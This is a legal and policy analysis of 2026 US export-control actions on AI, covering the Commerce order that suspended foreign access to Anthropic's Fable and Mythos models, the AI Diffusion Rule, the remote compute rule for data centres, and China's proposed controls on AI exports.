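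The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for a worldwide order because it lists particular countries and refers to "specific" exports. A ban limited to China would be easy to evade, since a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Canada. But someone can divert almost any valuable item through a third country, and if that risk were enough to justify a worldwide order, the rule's limits would have no effect. BIS has often sent such letters to chip companies, but those dealt with particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

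The emerging-technology provision fits a worldwide order better, but it may require consultation first. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licences do, S&P Global reports.

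That answer is reasonable for the military-intelligence rule, which exists so that BIS can act quickly and privately. But it does not explain how the department could use the emerging-technology provision without following that provision's own process. The government seems to have used the broader emerging-technology power with the speed allowed under the military-intelligence rule.

### Is a reply to a prompt an export?

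Even if Lutnick could use both provisions, they cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that when someone abroad uses a hosted model, access to a capability crosses the border, not possession of a technology.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls model weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights. A control on weights alone would have applied to some Anthropic employees who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and Rozenshtein warns that it might have shut out the researchers who could repair the flaw.

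For foreigners inside the United States, the department had to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one because it does not reveal the technology. An Indian engineer in Boston who asks Fable to check a spreadsheet learns nothing about Fable's weights, architecture or code, so under BIS's explanation Anthropic does not seem to have released anything.

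BIS's treatment of cloud computing also suggests that it lacks power over remote access to controlled technology. Its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 are still on its website, and Mayer Brown reports that companies widely rely on them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS this power. Critics take the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't have it now, but the bill is weaker evidence than the opinions because legislators sometimes write a law just to remove a doubt.

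The regulations on ordinary software provide another comparison. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, so a firm in Texas can let a foreign employee run a compiled program without a deemed-export licence, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct part of the source code from it. A Fable user gets even less than that employee, because the user never has a copy of the program.

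The government's best answer to these comparisons is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, so that the new model acquires some of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. A company that sells its model's answers may therefore be handing its technology to rivals a little at a time.

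Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also reverse-engineer object code, with difficulty, yet the EAR do not treat providing it as a release. The analogy is imperfect because distillation may be the more practical way to copy what matters. But distillation produces a model with different weights, which makes it harder to say that anyone has released the original. Either way, the argument about distillation justifies stopping customers who harvest answers on a large scale, but not cutting off a translator in Lisbon who sends ten prompts a day.

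Another theory is that the model's answer is itself the export. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs, such as ones that would enable a cyberattack, arguably meet that definition. Since the user receives the answer, this theory doesn't depend on whether access to the model counts as a release. The Law Reform Institute found that models from four US developers would produce information that was probably controlled, which makes the theory plausible.

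That is a promising basis for regulating hosted models, but Lutnick did not use it. The letter imposed the licence requirement on the models rather than on a category of answers, and it identified no controlled item that the answers might help someone make or use. Most of Fable's output is irrelevant to export control. Rozenshtein argues that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

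Some of the arguments available to Anthropic are weak too. Harvard Law Review suggests the company might rely on the EAR's exception for widely disseminated software, but Anthropic would have trouble also arguing that using a hosted model transfers nothing to the user. If use transfers nothing, then offering the model to the public did not publish it either.

The government might have had a slightly stronger case on one point if it had used a sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury already uses the Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so officials would not have needed to call a service an export. But that route is shakier overall, according to Harvard Law Review, partly because the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

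### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its legal-technology platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It mainly argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

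Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

Legion would have faced an obstacle in any case, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. That law lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or that skipped a required procedure. Without it, a company has little chance of overturning an export order just because BIS explained it badly or consulted nobody, which were among the most common complaints about the June letter.

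Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the power Congress gave them. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court read a similar exemption in an older export law that way. This is partly why the meaning of "export" matters so much. If access to a model is not an export, the department exceeded its authority and a court can rule that it did, but if access is an export, a judge will rarely ask whether the department used its authority wisely.

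The order's short duration would also have made a challenge harder. A court normally dismisses a challenge to an order that no longer exists, though it can make an exception for brief measures that the government is likely to repeat against the same party. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. But Legion was only a customer, and the government might never again cut off a model that Legion used. BIS could avoid a ruling for years by withdrawing each letter before a judge decides the case.

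### Did the danger justify the order?

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless makes the case that if officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. A public rule takes months to write, and attackers can do great damage in a few days.

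Anthropic's own description of its models supports this concern. The company says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with more safeguards, so a complete bypass would have given those abilities to the public. Officials who had just learned of a partial bypass could not have known how much further it went. They also expected the lockdown to be short, and one told Axios it might end within weeks, once the government had strengthened its own security.

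These are good reasons for a pause of a few days, but a suspension of eighteen days needs better evidence, and the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company tested the reported technique and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, suspending Fable did little to stop them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

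Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at the centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The two accounts are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness. But the public has seen no government assessment that explains why this weakness was serious enough to withdraw the model.

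Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials were not planning similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

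Later events make it less likely that the order was pure retaliation. Officials negotiated with Anthropic almost daily and withdrew the controls within three weeks. On 26 June Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe this as an extension of the restrictions to OpenAI. That is an overstatement, because OpenAI was responding to a request, while Anthropic faced criminal penalties.

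### A nationality rule for a security flaw

Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a bad way to decide who should lose access. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the order as written applied only to foreigners, including cyber-defence teams in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. American attackers lost access only because the company could not tell users apart by nationality.

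A defender can reply that export law gives BIS no power over Americans at home, so BIS used the power it had. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly treats the order as a disputed safety measure that officials carried out with the wrong instrument. It argues that the order targeted foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This explanation makes the order look less hostile, but it also suggests that the reach of export law, rather than the danger, determined who lost access.

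The government had previously avoided some of this harm. In Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), former White House and State Department official Chris McGuire recalled that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because it worried about the effect on American businesses. McGuire thought the security risks from powerful models were real and the government was right to take them seriously, but he called its method ad hoc and chaotic.

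The order did not restrict US citizens or permanent residents, and many people born abroad are one or the other. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore seem to exaggerate the damage to American laboratories when they say that a ban on foreign nationals would shut most of the laboratories' engineers out of their best models. Their reason is that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. Still, Lutnick thought the loss of access important enough to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks.

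R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, which a hosted model lacks. Inspectors can check a chip's serial number, but an AI company may know little about a customer beyond an email address, an internet address and what the customer typed into a form. The argument holds for controls based on nationality, but it does not show that governments cannot control hosted models, since Anthropic cut off every user within hours. A provider can easily close a model to everyone but may struggle to close it only to the people a government wants to exclude.

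The eventual repair was much narrower. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also made Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often. The classifier weakens the case for a control that had no time limit and covered every foreigner and every use. But nobody could have installed it on the evening of 12 June, so it does not show that the first night's shutdown was unnecessary.

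### What Anthropic and Congress objected to

Anthropic complied with the order but called it disproportionate. In its statement that evening, it argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass of its safeguards would halt almost every new release if the government applied the same standard across the industry. It said no developer can currently make a model that resists every bypass attempt.

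The company supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar power in an essay shortly before the letter arrived, along with protection against political favouritism. The company had a large commercial stake in the outcome and so had reason to ask for more process, but its complaint that officials had given it only verbal evidence resembles the WTO judges' criticism of American procedure in the shrimp case.

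Members of Congress also worried about how the letter would affect other companies. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of new models. Spencer Fane notes that the executive order expressly rejected mandatory licensing. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A company that hears this has good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

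### How foreign governments reacted

Allied governments mostly took the order as a warning about dependence. Two days later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that losing Fable and Mythos showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, and that it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council described the order as another step towards making such cut-offs normal and called for more European digital autonomy.

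Politicians in Britain and the Netherlands responded similarly. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* notes that many of them did not directly blame the United States. They argued that if a foreign government can withdraw an important technology without warning, their countries need alternatives. That argument would hold even if Lutnick had acted lawfully and for good reasons.

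IAPP rejects the idea that the United States deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe, and points out that Americans lost the models too. This fairly describes the first two weeks, but it applies less well after 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Mythos back for a list of US organisations while allied governments and companies had to wait.

On 13 June the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that customers can download and run themselves, and promoted it as free of border restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this release, and others from Brazil and Japan, as responses to the order. The order may have influenced the marketing, but training a frontier model takes too long for the order to have prompted the development of GLM-5.2. The order strengthened plans that other countries already had. The EU, for example, had begun its programme to reduce dependence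 on foreign technology before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

### Applying the sanctions-framework distinction

The order was an ad hoc measure with a stated security aim, so it is one of the mixed cases that the distinction does not settle. Officials' motives do not make it much easier to classify. They wanted to prevent cyberattacks, but they also wanted future cooperation from a company that had reportedly refused a request, and pressure to change a target's behaviour is typical of sanctions.

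But the company under pressure was American, and most of the foreigners who lost access had done nothing that the US government wanted to punish or change. So it is inaccurate to call the order a sanction on them, and even less accurate to call it a compliance framework, because Lutnick published no conditions that anyone could meet.

The order had a strong basis in international law because it regulated a US company. Lutnick's reference to re-exports might have raised a harder question if a foreign company had been reselling access from abroad, but Anthropic's shutdown left that question moot. The order's basis in US law was much weaker, since the department probably stretched the meaning of "export" and may have skipped a required process. On the merits, a pause of a few days was defensible, but the government never gave the public enough evidence to justify keeping every foreigner out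 until the end of June.

Lutnick could have corrected several of these faults and still sent a private letter to one company. The letter would have been just as ad hoc but considerably easier to defend if it had given Anthropic the technical evidence, expired after a week unless the department renewed it, and exempted the company's own researchers and trusted defenders in allied countries from the start.

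## Are general rules on compute and model weights more legitimate than ad hoc orders?

The June letter set out no conditions that anyone could read in advance, which a general framework is supposed to fix. The United States has written two for AI, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and the remote compute rule of November 2026. BIS published both and gave both a security aim. Both also regulated far more conduct abroad than the letter did.

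### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Federal Register, BIS described its January 2025 controls on chips and model weights as necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. They required a licence to send advanced AI chips to anyone in any country, but made exceptions for many transactions. The eighteen allies in the top tier were exempt. A buyer in most other countries could receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 units of total processing performance a year without a licence, which was about 1,700 leading chips at the time. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) also describes an authorisation that let large cloud companies build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

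BIS added entry 4E091 to its control list, which covered closed weights from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foreign direct product rule extended the entry to weights trained outside the United States, if the developer had used advanced chips that BIS controls.

Suppose a Chinese company in Hangzhou trained a large closed model on such chips and gave a copy of the weights to a Chinese carmaker in Shenzhen. The licence requirement covered transfers within a country as well as exports, so the Hangzhou company would have needed a US licence even though its only connection with the United States was the chips.

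BIS controlled weights trained abroad because a developer could otherwise have avoided the rule by training its model in a foreign data centre and handing it over there. The exemption for published weights weakens this reason. The Hangzhou company could have avoided the licence by posting its weights online for everybody, including any army that BIS wanted to keep them from. BIS had little choice about the exemption, since the EAR does not cover published material.

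BIS never enforced any part of the rule. On 13 May 2025 it announced a plan to repeal the rule, told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Companies would otherwise have had to start complying two days later. The formal rescission came in November 2026, although commentators often date the repeal to May 2025, as National Law Review does. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights.

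For the eighteen months in between, the published regulations contained a licence requirement that officials had promised to ignore. People can plan around a published rule only if they know whether it applies, and companies became unsure about other rules too. The Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement, which covered Chinese-owned companies outside China, to a different part of the EAR, and companies asked whether that requirement was suspended as well (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after its announcement, that the older requirement had been in force all along (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

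Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but he did not rely on it. It could have covered the weights of Mythos and Fable, but not a customer's prompts.

### The remote compute rule

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Under its main provision, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 D:5 countries, which include China, Russia and Iran.

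BIS calculates TPP from a chip's peak speed and the bit length of the numbers it processes. National Law Review estimates that it takes relatively few current Nvidia chips to exceed the limit.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Because the limit is fixed, it gets stricter with each generation of chips even if BIS never amends it.

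The limit is already low by the standard of 4E091. Working with 8-bit numbers at their theoretical top speed, chips with a combined 12,000,000 TPP perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second and would need more than two years without a pause to reach 10^26 operations. A customer just over the limit could therefore easily adapt or run an existing frontier model, but is not training one. BIS worries about adapting and running models as well. Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026) quotes it as saying that such computing capacity can "train and run" models that support military and intelligence work.

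This limit counts only the computing power available to companies from China and the other listed places, so a data centre in Norway with 100,000 chips and no such customers stays below it. The Diffusion Rule's limit of 26,900,000 TPP counted every chip that an ordinary foreign buyer received in a year. WilmerHale expects more companies to cross the new limit than would have crossed the old one, but this difference makes that doubtful.

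A supplier selling chips to a data centre must obtain the checks the data centre has run on its own customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

BIS exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests videos or products, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new text, images or code doesn't qualify.

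A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. This one does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also describe a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with an exception for approved companies. Other provisions restrict foreign factories that make advanced chips for designers BIS hasn't approved. Holland & Knight expect these provisions to disrupt some Israeli firms immediately.

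### How renting a chip became a transfer

For nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS held that providing cloud computing power is not an export. The new rule avoids this problem by regulating the chip instead of the service. When a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS now treats the change in how its chips are used as an in-country transfer.

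That theory has some support in the definition of a transfer, but it fits badly where a data centre was already serving Chinese companies before 19 November and carries on, because no chip moves and its use doesn't change. BIS still gave such operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not say which prohibition the licence would lift. The practical threat is clearer, because operators without a licence face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

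Congress could have settled the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear power over remote access. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

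IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, supports the bill on the grounds that existing controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also urged Congress to pass the bill. It is awkward for BIS to have asked for the power and then acted without it, though that doesn't prove that the rule is unlawful.

Since 2023 the EAR have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. BIS now also says that this wording always covered chips in a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half the computing power. It advises companies to report themselves if they broke the requirement.

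If a data centre bought 100 B200 chips in 2025 to rent 60 of them to a Chinese company, the sale needed a licence on BIS's reading, even though the rented chips come to 2,160,000 TPP, far below the new limit. National Law Review calls this retroactive. BIS can answer that it has only explained what "for" means, and the word can mean that. But few data centres would have read it that way, given the agency's published advice on cloud computing. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reported that serving Chinese technology companies had not been illegal until 16 November.

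### A Malaysian-owned data centre in Singapore

Suppose a company from Kuala Lumpur owns a data centre in Singapore with 1,000 B200 chips, and rents 300 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. That is 10,800,000 TPP, which is below the limit. The subsidiary then asks for 50 more. The total would rise to 12,600,000 TPP, so the operator needs permission from BIS before it agrees, even though the chips would stay in its racks.

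The operator can't avoid the limit by providing the extra 50 chips from a second site in Johor if the two sites work as a single pool. WilmerHale's account of the rule suggests that different Chinese customers count towards the same total, so two unrelated companies renting 170 chips each would also put the operator over the limit. Renting the chips to a Singaporean start-up that trains models for the Shanghai company wouldn't help either.

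| Who | Where they act | What the remote compute rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| American chip supplier | United States | Obtain the data centre's customer checks, and a licence where one is needed |
| Taiwanese server maker | Taiwan | The same, before it ships servers to Singapore |
| Malaysian-owned operator | Singapore | Find out who owns its customers, and get a licence before exceeding the limit |
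| Shanghai company's subsidiary | Singapore | No licence of its own, but the operator will ask who owns it |
| Shanghai parent company | China | Nothing, although its address is what triggers the control |

Only the American supplier acts in the United States, so the US government has to rely mainly on the protective principle for the server maker and the operator.

Regardless of the subsidiary, a supplier needs a licence to send the operator even one more B200, because Singapore is one of the five listed countries and the operator has no American parent. This would still be true if the operator dropped every Chinese customer and served only Singaporean hospitals. An Amazon or Microsoft data centre in Singapore can receive the same chip without that licence. The Straits Times describes the result as a two-tier market.

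The American neighbour would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to the subsidiary, because the worldwide control has no exception for American operators abroad. But the rule would not apply if the subsidiary rented chips in Virginia, because chips installed in the United States have never been exported, according to National Law Review.

### Circumvention and diversion

BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) gives the official justification that existing restrictions should not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". This is a good argument, because a ban on selling chips to a Chinese laboratory achieves little if the laboratory can use the same chips over the internet. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was remotely using about 2,300 leading chips. Even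 if they had all been older H100s, that would have been three times the new limit.

The requirement for the five countries has a different justification. BIS says they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone might secretly send the chips on to China. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia. It denies the allegations, and investigations in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States continue. If the allegations are true, they help to justify closer checks on shipments to South-East Asia, but they have little bearing on a data centre that keeps its chips and rents them out openly.

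BIS gave less reason for including Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that the rule never explains why Brazil is listed with four South-East Asian hubs, and suggests that the reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém. The text quoted by Último Segundo mentions diversion only as a concern about the five countries together, so a Brazilian official who wanted to rebut the charge would not know which shipments to investigate.

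Washington's treatment of its own data centres also weakens the justification. If 334 chips held by a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore threaten American security, the same chips in Virginia presumably do too. In the gambling dispute at the WTO, the United States was faulted for appearing to allow at home what it forbade to foreigners. American officials could answer that they can inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to stop, but have no such powers in Singapore. That would be a fair answer if anyone were carrying out those inspections, but the rule does not require them.

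BIS is now also willing to license H200 chips for China, provided that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. This fits the official account better than it first appears to, because a Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H200s triggers a licence requirement whether it buys or rents them. The seller needs a licence from BIS if the company buys the chips, and the data-centre operator needs one if the company rents them in a third country. However, the policy suggests that BIS regards the quantity as a reason to ask questions rather than as a danger in itself.

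### Comparing the rule with the June letter

Publishing the rule and giving it a security aim did not reduce its reach. If anything, making it general extended that reach, because a rule for everyone who holds an advanced chip binds people in every country that has one, while an order binds only the company that receives it. The June letter governed a business in California, but the remote compute rule governs operators in Singapore, and the Diffusion Rule would have governed two Chinese companies exchanging a file in China.

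Generality did bring other advantages. An operator can add up its chips to work out whether it needs a licence, but nobody could have predicted the June letter that way. The exemption for recommender systems spares one harmless use, whereas the letter cut off every foreigner's use of two models, including harmless uses such as translating a menu. Existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the letter.

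Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. BIS released the rule three days before it took effect and is collecting comments only afterwards. Officials decide each licence application individually, so no applicant is guaranteed a particular outcome. The rule also lets BIS send a company an is-informed letter, the same kind Anthropic received, saying that it needs a licence for a specified shipment, even if the company has no reason to think the rule covers it.

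BIS may also add countries to the list, and the UAE's experience suggests how a country can improve its position. In July 2026 BIS agreed to let the UAE government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence. It cited the country's efforts against diversion and its military partnership with the United States, including its support for a recent American operation. It also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to invest in American data centres. Preventing diversion is part of the rule's stated aim, but attracting investment to the United States is not. The announcement doesn't prove that the UAE bought its exemption, but a diplomat from another country would find it hard to conclude that security was the only consideration.

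BIS also puts pressure on governments. Officials deciding whether to license a shipment to Brazil will consider how well Brazil controls its own exports and how far its authorities cooperate with the United States, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, controls on other kinds of chips or a lower rank in the American licensing system. The United States can reasonably ask whether a country can stop smugglers before sending it sensitive goods. Threatening a country's unrelated exports because it won't enforce American law is much closer to a sanction, and this threat appears in a published rule with a security aim.

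### How China and the five countries responded

China's charge of "long-arm jurisdiction" accurately describes the duties on foreign operators, but it is less accurate for the licences that American exporters need before they ship. Its Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" without naming any, and China has not used Decree 835 against the rule. The timing may explain some of this caution. Veja's *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos* notes that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen that week, and that quick retaliation could have damaged their trade truce.

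The governments whose companies must apply for licences reacted much more mildly. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details and looking for ways to keep "trusted access" for local companies. They also said they do not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, "including export controls", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that Brazil's government began assessing the impact. The press has paid less attention to the governments of Thailand and Indonesia.

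Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia. The bank CIMB estimates that Malaysia's growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower if data centres were disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction were postponed. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani nevertheless said operators should comply, and told Reuters that the rule would give investors "clear direction". A week later, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview carried by The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

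Johari's remark is the best evidence that foreigners accept a published rule more easily than an ad hoc order. After the June letter, politicians in several allied countries talked about becoming less dependent on the United States, and none praised the letter's clarity. But Malaysia was in a different position from those countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, much of which would be worthless without American chips, so its ministers had good reason to sound agreeable whatever they thought of American jurisdiction.

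On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but not similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. He was describing a demand that those chips go only to the United States. The November rule contains no such demand, so *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) conflates two disputes. Anwar's reason applies to both. He accepted that the United States may set terms for its own companies but denied that it may set them for everyone else's. Because his objection is about nationality, it would not matter to him whether Washington imposed its terms by letter or by regulation.

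Malaysia can also remove part of the problem. It has promised to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve certain companies that the United States has blacklisted. If it does so under its own law, the instruction will have as firm a basis as the Dutch controls on Dutch chipmaking equipment, even if Malaysia is acting under pressure.

Malaysia and Singapore say they need more help from Washington to do this. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, months before it learned that BIS was interested in the company. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it then got very little information from Supermicro, an American server maker, and had told the American authorities so. She declined to speculate on behalf of the US Justice Department or the FBI, but said law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted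 access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). On 1 December, Johari asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia, because his officials could not enforce the controls without them (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The first monthly reports on chips shipped to American-owned recipients in the five countries were due at BIS the same day.

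## Does the answer change when China or the EU is the regulator?

Anyone can test a criterion for judging these controls by swapping the parties. If an American rule is improper, a Chinese rule with the same reach, aim and effects should be improper too. A different verdict is justified only if something besides the regulator's identity differs, for instance if one buyer's army is preparing an invasion.

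The sanctions-framework distinction passes this test on paper because it mentions no country. Passing is only weak evidence that the distinction is sound, since a bad criterion can also treat every country alike. The test is more useful for finding out which objections to American controls people would still make if another government wrote the rule.

### China's proposed controls on AI exports

China keeps a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. In Announcement 48 of 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. Of those 23, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six that nobody could export and 17 that would need a licence.

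The bans cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents (AI that carries out tasks on its own) for use in such systems. A third ban applies to large models that companies train on China's "core data", the most sensitive category of data under its law, and then offer as services, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

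The licence list includes tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation software for Chinese and minority languages. It also includes agents that reach set scores for planning tasks, using tools or working together. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that a product would not need a licence merely because it has agent functions.

For large models, the licence requirement covers the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. It applies if the model meets any one of three conditions:

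- the developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports, using Epoch AI's estimates, that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ranking condition is much vaguer. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others", and doesn't specify a ranking body. A developer can count its model's parameters before release, but can't know whether a leaderboard will rank the model high enough to meet the condition.

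A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would need a licence whatever its size, with exceptions for data that is lawfully public and for very small amounts used with safeguards. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) implies that a model would need a licence only if it met this condition as well as the size and ranking thresholds. The Chinese law firm treats the data condition as a separate ground, and notes that it can apply even if the data never leaves China.

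### What counts as an export of a model

MOFCOM said in a statement published with the draft that the answer depends on whether restricted technology moves abroad from China.

| How foreigners would get a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| They send prompts to a model hosted in China | Not an export |
| They run a lightweight version on a phone or other device | Not an export |
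| They receive the weights and run the model themselves | Export, licence needed |
| They use a copy in the Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Export, automatic licence may be available |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Export, automatic licence may be available |
| They download weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

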